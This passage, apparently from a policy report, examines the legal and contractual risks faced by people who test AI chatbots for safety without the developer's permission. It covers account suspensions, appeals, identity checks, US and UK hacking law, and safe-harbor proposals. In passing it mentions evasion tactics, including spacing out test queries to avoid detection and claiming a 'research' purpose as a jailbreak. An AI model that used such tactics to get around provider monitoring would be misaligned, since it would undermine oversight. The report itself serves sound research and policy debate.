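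### How a developer notices a tester

Automated systems find most of the suspicious activity because there is so much traffic. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching against known illegal files, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Staff may then review what these systems flag. When deciding how to respond, OpenAI considers how serious the violation is and whether the customer has broken its rules before.

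A safety test can set off these systems without any jailbreak, as Plumbline's long run of overdose questions might. Mixing in ordinary questions and spreading the work over several weeks would make the account less conspicuous. But the test would take longer, and the more a tester does to avoid detection, the harder it will find it to argue later that it acted openly and in good faith.

Providers often respond gradually. OpenAI may begin with a warning, then suspend the account temporarily or close it permanently. It lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the reasons for a warning, but says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or close the account, and it says that a blocked reply is not in itself evidence of a violation.

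Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on the level of violations across the whole account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. If a laboratory uses one account for all its work, one doctoral student's jailbreak study could lead to a warning for the entire laboratory. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold while its members' own accounts remain in good standing.

### What a suspension costs a study

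Suspended testers usually lose more in access and staff time than in unrefunded payments. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeated suspensions without refunds soon cost testers hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. OpenAI does not refund consumer payments unless the law requires it, and it caps its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid for the service over the previous year. Under these terms, a wrongly suspended tester could not recover the cost of staff time.

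The damage to the results is harder to repair. If Orrin closes Plumbline's account after 1,700 of the 4,000 replies, the missing 2,300 are unlikely to be a random selection. A cautious researcher might well have left the overdose questions until last, in which case the 1,700 replies come mostly from the easier questions and Tilly looks safer than it is. Asking the questions in random order prevents most of this bias, though the sample is still smaller than planned. If Plumbline continues on another account a month later, Orrin may have changed Tilly in the meantime. If Plumbline instead drops Tilly from the table, the company with the strictest enforcement goes unrated.

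Testers whose accounts are banned can also lose their evidence. Anthropic lets banned users of its consumer plans log in to export their data, but may restrict what they can retrieve, depending on the violation. The sensible precaution is to save each transcript outside the account as soon as the reply arrives. This doesn't help researchers who need the same account for other work, and Longpre and colleagues considered the risk of losing such an account a major deterrent.

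### Appeals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have an appeals procedure. OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email announcing the restriction and offers a separate form to people who cannot reach that email. Anthropic's customers have to log in with the banned account to find the appeal form. OpenAI does not promise to restore an account after a review, and neither company's public guidance sets a deadline for a decision or lists safety research as a ground for appeal. A tester can still explain that it was testing the product's safety, but it would then also be admitting a violation of OpenAI's policy.

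Anthropic (2026) reported in January that it had banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. Bans rose almost eightfold, and overturned bans rose from about 3 per cent of appeals to about 11 per cent.

The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The figures cover every kind of ban, including those for signing up from an unsupported country, and Anthropic does not count researchers separately. The figures also don't show what share of bans were mistaken, since only about one in 29 banned accounts led to an appeal. They do show that some appeals succeed, though most fail.

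### Identity checks

An unannounced test depends on the tester looking like any other customer, and identity checks make that harder. Anthropic began requiring government identity documents and live selfies for some consumer accounts in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic may ask customers to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Individuals need the physical document, not a scan. Someone verifying for an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI requires identity or age checks for some accounts and may disable accounts whose holders do not complete them.

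An identity check need not expose a test. Plumbline's researcher can pass an individual check truthfully, and most people at Orrin will not recognize her name. Anthropic also promises to use verification data only to confirm identity and to meet legal and safety obligations. If it keeps that promise, its product staff should not be searching the records for known evaluators. A separate company, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can consult them when it needs to, for instance during an appeal.

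The risk is greater for people who test often. Once a developer has banned a verified person, a new email address and bank card may no longer be enough to open a second account. A well-known evaluator may be recognisable by name, and an organisation that has to verify as an organisation immediately reveals its identity. One solution is to recruit volunteers who each use their own account, but the group then has to train them all to run the test the same way.

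Age checks make it hard for an adult tester to see what a chatbot tells a 15-year-old, because the tester has to get the teenage version of the product. Registering with a false birth date breaks OpenAI's requirement that users give accurate information, and a strict age check would block the attempt anyway. Recruiting teenagers would satisfy the terms on age, but few ethics committees would want to approve a study in which children ask a chatbot about suicide.

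### Evidence that the terms deter research

The main evidence is still a March 2024 review by Longpre and colleagues. They read the public policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For each company's main system they recorded, among other things, whether outsiders could get deeper access, whether the company protected good-faith researchers, and whether it explained and reviewed its enforcement decisions. They also drew on their own and their colleagues' experiences as testers.

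Only OpenAI and Meta offered access beyond a model's ordinary outputs. Only Google and Inflection gave customers any justification when they enforced their rules, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Cohere had the most useful exception for testers. It allowed deliberate stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API, as long as the tester reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the result.

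"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with the most known suspensions at Midjourney, an image-generation company. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. It does describe the case of an artist who showed that Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that if a customer's deliberate infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

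Since 2024, the procedures around enforcement have improved more than the rules themselves. Anthropic now has an appeals form and publishes the number of appeals, and OpenAI has added a bounty for safety problems. But OpenAI's policy now explicitly forbids unsolicited safety testing, and identity checks have made it harder to start again after a ban.

It is much harder to establish how much research the terms prevent. Longpre and colleagues reported that some fellow researchers chose milder topics or delayed publication because they feared losing their accounts. They acknowledged that their sample left out everyone the terms had deterred altogether, the people most worth asking, and noted that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The clearest sign of large-scale deterrence in their paper comes from another industry. A 2023 news report said that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying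 the social network X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them.

A good deal of testing evidently goes ahead without an agreement. The Government Accountability Office tested four chatbots unannounced, and groups regularly publish ratings of named products. However, a federal watchdog has little to fear from a suspended account, and several of the groups that publish ratings have good relations with developers. The risk of suspension or legal action probably does deter students and small organisations, but nobody has measured the effect. The public record contains few suspensions or legal threats against AI safety testers in 2025 and 2026. More documented cases would strengthen the argument that testers are deterred, but their scarcity is only weak evidence that companies have shown restraint, because researchers who want their accounts back have good reason to keep quiet.

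### Why developers want these terms

A tester's traffic can look exactly like an attacker's. Someone checking whether a chatbot will help with a nerve agent sends the same prompts as someone who wants one, and rephrases them after each refusal. The developer sees only the text and some facts about the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes systems that check content and behaviour for signs of harm, and lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses OpenAI may prohibit.

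An open exception for research would be easy to abuse, since anyone can claim to be a researcher, and telling a chatbot that a request is for research is already an old jailbreak. Checking every claim would take staff, and in early 2026 Anthropic was banning about 63,000 accounts a day. Developers also have commercial reasons not to offer an open exception. Thousands of systematic questions may come from a rival who wants the answers as training data, and OpenAI tightened its rules against that in the November policy.

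These are good reasons to monitor accounts and stop suspicious ones quickly, but weaker reasons to forbid unsolicited safety testing by contract. Such a ban will not deter a terrorist, but it may deter a university's lawyers. Longpre and colleagues similarly argued that enforcement in general can discourage well-meaning people from studying the weaknesses that malicious people exploit. Not every test resembles an attack, either. Plumbline's questions about painkillers are like those an anxious patient would ask, although there are far more of them.

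### When a breach of terms counts as hacking

In the United States, the main worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets victims sue. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, unsolicited safety tests of ChatGPT might be federal crimes.

Courts have largely moved away from treating a breach of a website's terms as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, but feared prosecution because the sites' terms prohibited false information. Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington held that violating a consumer website's terms would not by itself break the act. He reasoned that otherwise each website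 owner could write its own criminal law. His ruling favours testers, but it does not bind other courts.

The Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* the following year. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. A bad motive for looking at permitted information is not enough. The court compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down. It left open whether a contract can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can.

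An ordinary rating seems safe under *Van Buren*. Plumbline's researcher has a valid account, types questions and reads the answers. Her access is authorized, so her purpose should not matter. A jailbreak is less certain. A developer could argue that a safeguard is a technical barrier and that the tester bypassed it. The tester could reply that a refusal does not close off any part of the computer, because the model generates each answer afresh rather than retrieving a restricted file. That reply seems stronger in cases like Plumbline's than for a prompt that extracts another customer's conversations, which looks much more like ordinary hacking.

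Testing after a ban is riskier than testing that only breaches the terms of service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a breach of terms alone did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that Power Ventures violated it by continuing after Facebook had expressly revoked its permission. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) may have changed the analysis, but a suspended tester who opens a second account has a much weaker defence than one who has not been told to stop.

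A company that sues under the act must usually also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which a few thousand chatbot replies would rarely cause. Companies can still use an accusation of hacking as a tactic. Longpre and colleagues point out that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

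In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, which it defined as access solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm. A jailbreak might count as a vulnerability, but an AI system's bad advice about painkillers probably does not, even though it could kill someone. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing, and the department can change it.

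Even if testing isn't hacking, a developer can still sue for breach of contract when it violates the terms of service. OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to private arbitration but let the company seek a court order to stop unauthorised use. A developer would find it difficult to win much money, because the test itself costs it little. X met this problem when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts in breach of X's terms and then published critical research. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Defending even a suit that fails can cost a small charity a year's budget in legal fees, so proposals for legal safe harbors usually begin with a promise not to sue.

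### Copyright law and bypassing safeguards

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a developer might argue that its safeguards are such measures and that a jailbreak circumvents them. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have one, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for another to cover research into bias in generative AI.

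The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in October 2024, although the Justice Department's computer crime section had supported protection for research on harmful outputs. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important. But it found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, including closing accounts, rather than from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved them.

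The decision helps testers less than an exemption would have, but its reasoning suggests that many jailbreaks fall outside section 1201. It did not settle the question for every technique, and a court could disagree. The exemptions granted in 2024 last until October 2027, when the next round is due to take effect.

### Britain's broader offence

Testers have less protection under British law. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by using a computer to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access and lacks the consent of someone who does. The maximum sentence for the basic offence is two years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove financial loss.

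Plumbline's researcher would have a reasonable argument in Britain too, since Orrin consented to her access when it sold her an account. But Orrin could argue that its consent didn't cover prompts that its terms forbid. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act without a defence for public-interest research, and British testers have no equivalent of *Van Buren* to rely on. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced plans for a defence covering researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Like the American charging policy, a defence in those terms would suit someone who finds a security hole far better than a consumer group that counts bad answers about medicines.

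## Safe harbors for good-faith testers

Because testers risk legal liability, most proposals to protect them rely on the developer promising a safe harbor. Such a promise amounts to advance consent for anyone who meets its conditions, so testers do not need to ask permission for each test.

The value of a safe harbor depends on whom it covers, which acts it allows, which consequences it rules out, what testers must do in return, and who decides whether they have done it. A weakness on any of these points can make the whole protection unreliable. If Orrin promised never to sue good-faith testers but kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, Plumbline's lawyers would have little reason to rely on the promise.

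There are four main designs for safe harbors. Longpre and colleagues drafted wording in 2024 for companies to adopt. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, launched its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* on 20 January 2026 as a ready-made text for its customers. That same month, Brundage and colleagues, writing mainly about formal audits, set out conditions that laws or company promises should meet. The fourth design, which is already in use, is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

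### Why testers need both kinds of protection

Suppose Orrin promises only not to sue. Its monitoring system could still flag the overdose questions and close Plumbline's account after 1,700 of the 4,000 replies, leaving Plumbline without a usable rating even though Orrin kept its promise. If Orrin instead promises only to leave testers' accounts open, Plumbline can collect all 4,000 replies and publish its finding that 9 per cent were unsafe, but Orrin's lawyers could then send it a letter about breach of contract.

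Longpre and colleagues therefore want companies to make both promises. Under the legal promise, a company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no copyright claim over bypassed safeguards, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. Under the technical promise, it would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any it had penalised wrongly. The company could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

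The technical promise is harder to keep, because the developer has to distinguish good-faith testers' accounts from those of malicious users. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. First, universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and give them keys to the developer's API. The developer could trace each key to the organisation that issued it, which would answer for any misuse. Meta has shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Second, the developer could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers.

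With a research key, the developer knows that a researcher is asking the questions, and the key works only for the API, not for the app. With an appeal, the test stays unannounced until the account is suspended. An appeal is better for a public rating, provided it is fast. Plumbline can accept a two-day delay, but in two months Orrin might have replaced the model behind Tilly.

Under HackerOne's statement, adopters exempt good-faith research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". This removes one ground for suspending a tester's account, but the statement does not oblige adopters to keep the account open or reopen it.

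Even if a company makes both promises, they bind only that company. If Tilly ran on a model licensed from another developer, Orrin's safe harbor would not bind that developer, and HackerOne's statement expressly excludes systems that the adopter does not own or control. A company also cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Companies that adopt HackerOne's statement promise not to report good-faith testers. If somebody else takes legal action, they also promise to help make it known that the research was in good faith, if the tester asks.

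### Who and what each design covers

| | Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne | Brundage and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Anyone who follows the rules | Anyone who reports to a company that has adopted the text | Researchers and auditors who follow best practice | Independent evaluators admitted by the developer |
| Acts allowed | Testing any behaviour, including forbidden outputs | Testing for flaws and unintended outcomes | Safety testing under disclosed rules | Testing for systemic risks |
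| Consequences ruled out | Legal action and account penalties | Legal action | Legal liability and account penalties | Legal and technical retaliation |
| Main conditions | Prompt report, a period of confidentiality, respect for privacy | No harm, results used mainly for safety, report to the company | Responsible disclosure, no misuse of sensitive data, no separate lawbreaking | No deliberate harm or threats, and a limited delay before publication |
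| Who decides | Independent reviewers, or a court afterwards | Not specified | Not specified, but possibly after a dispute arises | Not specified |

HackerOne and Longpre et al. both define testers by their conduct, so an artist or a student gets the same protection as a university laboratory. This matters for ratings because a consumer group may have neither academic status nor a relationship with the developer.

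HackerOne's definition of good-faith AI research covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which includes an AI system's bad advice about painkillers. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy on prosecutions refers only to security flaws. HackerOne had asked the department how the policy applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

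The wide definition may still not help a tester, because each company decides which of its systems its programme covers. According to HackerOne's guidance, adopting the safe harbor does not change the programme's scope. A company could therefore display the safe harbor badge on a programme that covers its website but not its chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, because they also have paid auditors in mind. Auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they audit, and might turn down the riskiest work for fear of being sued if a critical report hurt sales or the share price. But blanket immunity could create what they call a liability gap, where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves Tilly, a clinic relies on the approval, and a patient dies. If the law shielded the auditor completely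 and Orrin escaped liability by pointing to the audit, the patient's family would have nobody to sue. A narrower safe harbor would protect the auditor from lawsuits by Orrin but still let the family sue the auditor.

### Who judges good faith

Good faith depends partly on motive, so it is easy to dispute. Under HackerOne's definition, a tester must use the findings "primarily" to promote the safety of the system or its users. A security firm that publishes ratings partly to attract customers might or might not meet that standard. The statement advises testers to contact the company before doing anything doubtful, which is sensible but rules out an unannounced test.

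For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company should not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both had that discretion in 2024. HackerOne agrees with this condition in its guidance, which recommends that the company and the researcher try to reach a common view and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. But HackerOne names no arbitrator, and the adopted statement does not include this rule.

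Researchers may be unsure whether they are protected even when a policy carries a safe harbor badge. An earlier vulnerability policy from Anthropic (2026) included HackerOne's older safe harbor for conventional security research, but protected only people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", had acted in good faith. A researcher reading both texts could not be sure which would prevail.

Brundage and colleagues would make testers show that they met the conditions. This is fair if the conditions cover things a tester can document, such as deleting personal data or reporting a dangerous flaw within a set time. Proving a motive is much harder. A safe harbor with a short list of required conduct, and a presumption of good faith for testers who can show they followed it, would remove most of the vagueness.

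### What the European code requires

The European chapter applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. It deals with "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Every signatory must consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

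Before releasing a model, signatories must have external evaluators test it for these risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, management and operations. They must also have relevant expertise, handle information securely and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. They get adequate access, information, computing power and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days for testing is suitable in most cases.

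A signatory may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed or was on the market before the code appeared. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on tests of relevant capabilities, apart from negligible differences, and the signatory must have no reason to expect materially greater risk. The signatory makes this comparison itself. The second case is when the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

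After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and, where available, its chain of thought. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. Signatories may use the test results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train their models on the questions or answers without the evaluators' permission.

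The protection against retaliation is stronger than anything in HackerOne's statement. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or for publishing the findings, provided the evaluators

- do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- do not deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law, and delete any they come across as soon as they legally can;
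- do not deliberately use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public;
- do not use their findings to threaten anybody;
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Evaluators must still give notice before publishing, but this is a large improvement for them over OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, which require written approval and set no deadline. However, the time limit is among the rules for models already on the market, so it may not shorten the review of tests done before release.

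Plumbline would probably get no protection from the code, even if Orrin had signed it. The promise covers evaluators admitted under the developer's criteria, but Plumbline bought a subscription. Ordinary mistakes about medicines are also quite different from the four risks the code lists, although it mentions public health among the broader types of risk developers should consider.

By early August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that month, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

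The fines are for breaches of the AI Act, which does not forbid retaliation against testers. A developer that ignores its promise weakens its evidence that it complies with the Act. A suspended evaluator can complain to the Commission, but the measure containing the promise provides no appeal or compensation.

### What developers have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbor to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. In a July 2024 copy of its bug bounty rules, the company promised safe harbor protection for "model issues research" that follows the policy. The rules also required testers to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

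Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but rightly found its scope ambiguous. The same rules told researchers to test only systems within the programme's scope, and placed jailbreaks and the content of model replies outside it. The rules also overrode OpenAI's other agreements where they conflicted. If that wording still applied, a tester could cite it against the current ban on unsolicited safety testing, though few lawyers would advise relying on it.

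OpenAI did not mention a safe harbor when it announced its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. SecurityWeek reported that the programme follows the rules of the company's security bounty, with several additions, so some protection may carry over to the risks the new programme covers.

Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, but the AI safe harbor entry is blank in the policy record dated 7 May 2026. Under that policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, though Anthropic invites people to report them by email. It generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its guidelines, but reserves the final decision. Participants must register with a HackerOne email address and mark their requests with their username, so Anthropic can recognise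 them from the start.

Anthropic and OpenAI also run bounties that give selected researchers permission to attack their models' safeguards. Anthropic's model safety bounty and OpenAI's biological risk bounty both require a non-disclosure agreement. Such programmes can get serious weaknesses fixed, but a group that wants to publish a comparison of products should check what it may disclose before joining one.

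HackerOne's launch announcement listed well-known customers, including Anthropic, but did not name any company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programmes, but customers have to select the AI version themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment on the launch. So the European code has far more formal support among the largest developers than either American model text, but it protects a much narrower group of people.

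### Laws that protect testers

A statute could require every developer to provide a safe harbor, including those that would never offer one voluntarily. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) notes that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not extended that encouragement to AI safety research. A policy brief from Stanford HAI urges lawmakers to make a safe harbor a top priority.

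Recent American legislation has focused on people inside AI companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors, which might include some paid evaluators. Neither is designed for testers whose only tie to the company is a customer account. Britain's planned defence to computer misuse charges would also do little for groups that rate chatbots.

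Images of child sexual abuse need separate rules, because producing them can be a crime whatever the tester's motive. Longpre and colleagues note that a company's safe harbor protects researchers from civil claims by that company but cannot remove criminal liability. They suggest that governments write protection for such tests into law where appropriate. In November 2025 the British government proposed this in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would authorize AI developers and child protection organizations to test whether a model will produce such images.

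This approach protects only named organisations, whereas the American model texts protect anyone who behaves properly. That restriction makes sense here because the test itself may create illegal material, and few people would want everyone to have the right to run such tests. Asking an AI system about medicines does not carry that risk, so this argument for licensing testers does not apply to most consumer ratings.

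### Attackers posing as researchers

Developers worry that criminals will exploit a safe harbor. On lawsuits, the proposal's defenders answer convincingly that protection depends on what the tester did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Someone who used a chatbot to plan a poisoning and never reported anything would fail every condition, so the developer would keep its full right to sue.

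The case for a safe harbor is weaker for account suspensions, since harm may occur before anyone reviews the account. A developer that sees repeated attempts to obtain instructions for a nerve agent has to act within minutes and cannot wait to find out whether the customer is a toxicologist. Vetting testers in advance solves this, but it means the developer knows about the testing beforehand. It also favours established institutions, and Longpre and colleagues concede that it would work poorly if companies accepted only a few partners.

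A reasonable compromise is for developers to match their response to the danger of the request. They could keep suspending accounts immediately for the most dangerous requests and offer genuine researchers a quick appeal or a vetted programme. For lower-risk requests, such as a long series of questions about painkillers, they could ask the customer for an explanation before closing the account. An attacker would gain little from this, because an ordinary patient could ask any of these questions.

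### Promises that end during a study

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise. HackerOne rejects retroactive withdrawal in its guidance, and an adopter can switch off the AI safe harbor only through HackerOne's staff. Anthropic may change its policy at any time, but the old version still governs vulnerabilities disclosed before the change.

Neither arrangement fully protects long studies. HackerOne's statement covers research reported "while this program is active", and Anthropic's rule also depends on the date of disclosure. If Plumbline started testing in March, Orrin ended its programme in May and Plumbline reported in June, Plumbline might lose protection for work it did while the promise was in force. A better clause would protect all testing done before the company withdrew its promise, whenever the tester reported it. Until companies offer such a clause, testers should save a dated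 copy of the promise and report serious flaws as they find them.

### Protection for publishing a rating

Most safe harbors come from software security, where testers mainly report flaws to a company so that it can fix them, whereas a rating group wants to inform the public. HackerOne's statement requires a report to the company but does not mention publication. Orrin could argue that it had waived its claims over the 4,000 prompts but not over the published table. Plumbline would reply that informing users is part of promoting their safety, which the definition includes. Plumbline's reading seems better, but a small charity should not have to pay for a lawsuit to establish it.

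Confidentiality conditions are a further problem. The 2024 proposal would have testers keep vulnerability details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anthropic's bounty policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and sets no deadline for giving it. These rules make sense for the phrasing that gets Tilly to recommend a fatal dose, but less clearly for the 9 per cent figure, which would not help an attacker.

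If they did cover it, a rating that Plumbline reported to Orrin on 1 June could appear at the end of August under the 90-day custom, or in mid-July under the European limit. Anthropic's wording would leave the date uncertain. A safe harbor for ratings should therefore expressly protect publication, as the European code does, and allow delay only for details that would help someone cause harm.

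## Whether a public rating needs the developer's consent

A contract can let a customer test a product but forbid publishing the results. Database companies have sold software on those terms since the 1980s, so their experience gives some idea of how a consent rule would affect public ratings of AI systems.

### The DeWitt clause

In 1982 David DeWitt was an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin and had developed one of the first parallel database systems (Dyck, *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, 2002). He wrote a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) and ran it on several commercial databases. Oracle's did badly. The company's founder, Larry Ellison, was displeased, and Oracle added a licence term forbidding anyone to publish benchmarks of its database without approval. Other vendors copied the term, which became known as the DeWitt clause.

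Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) cites the clause as a main reason many published comparisons hide product names. Some people don't run a benchmark at all if they know they can't publish it, according to Cube's *DeWitt Clause or can you benchmark a database*. Anonymous results can still help an engineer studying how databases work in general, but they would be almost useless to a parent reading Plumbline's rating, who needs to know which chatbot gave the bad advice about painkillers.

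Databricks, a data company, dropped its own DeWitt clause in November 2021, days after publishing a benchmark in which it beat its rival Snowflake. Its new terms included what it called a "DeWitt Embrace" clause, which requires a competitor that benchmarks Databricks to accept being benchmarked in return. SingleStore also dropped its ban, and its *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking* argues that anyone should be able to test and compare databases openly. Companies find it easier to make this argument when they expect to win the comparison. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* reports that many cloud vendors still have restrictions in their terms.

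### Publication bans in AI and cloud terms

The rules that most affect AI safety raters, such as OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing, restrict testing and do not mention publication. But OpenAI's ban can have much the same effect as a DeWitt clause, which bars publishing test results without the vendor's consent, because a group that publishes an unsolicited safety rating of ChatGPT is also publishing evidence that it broke the contract.

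Customers who reach a model through a cloud company also have that company's terms to read. In January 2020, the database blog Small Datum quoted a clause in Amazon's cloud terms under which customers who benchmarked the service agreed that Amazon could benchmark their products and publish the results, regardless of those products' own terms. In *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer read Google's cloud terms as requiring written consent to publish benchmarks of Cloud Spanner, one of its databases. A rule for one database does not necessarily apply to an AI model from the same company. Cloud companies often revise their terms, so a rater should save a copy when it opens its account.

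A reciprocal clause, which requires a tester to let others test its own products, is fair enough between competitors. It places no burden on a consumer group, which has no product to test. A security firm that rates AI models and also sells AI software would have to let others test and rate that software, which seems reasonable.

### What American law does to a publication ban

New York's attorney general brought an early challenge to a consent requirement for reviews. The software company Network Associates had told customers that they could not publish reviews of its products without its consent, and it invoked the rule against a magazine that had compared firewalls. In 2003 a New York court found the wording deceptive, partly because it implied that the restriction came from "rules and regulations" outside the contract. The decision did not rule out a more honestly worded ban.

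The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any term in a form contract (a standard contract that the customer cannot negotiate) that stops an individual from reviewing the seller's goods, services or conduct. It also voids terms that penalise the reviewer or take over the copyright in the review. The act's definition of a review includes a "performance assessment", which describes a safety rating well. The Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce the act. A reviewer cannot sue under it, but can defend against a company's lawsuit by pointing out that the term was void from the start.

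Whether the act protects a rater depends on who agreed to the terms and whether they could negotiate them. Suppose Orrin adds a DeWitt clause to Tilly's consumer terms. Plumbline's researcher opened the account in her own name and had no chance to negotiate, so the clause should be void against her. If Plumbline had bought a business plan, the customer would be an organisation, and the act refers to individuals. An evaluator who negotiated early access has even less protection. The act does not cover negotiated contracts, and it lets companies protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so it would do little to limit publication review.

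The act also protects the review more clearly than the testing behind it. Orrin could accept that the researcher may publish but still object to her using a script to collect the replies. She might answer that a ban on testing is in effect a ban on reviewing, since nobody can assess a chatbot's safety without asking it dangerous questions. That argument has some force, but a small charity would be unwise to rely on it without legal advice.

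### When a company can sue over the rating itself

A company can also sue because a rating is false. The best-known American case began in 1970, when *Consumer Reports* reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, for product disparagement, which is roughly defamation of a product. The trial judge found the sentence false, because the sound moved along the wall between the speakers, and concluded that the engineer responsible must have known that it was false.

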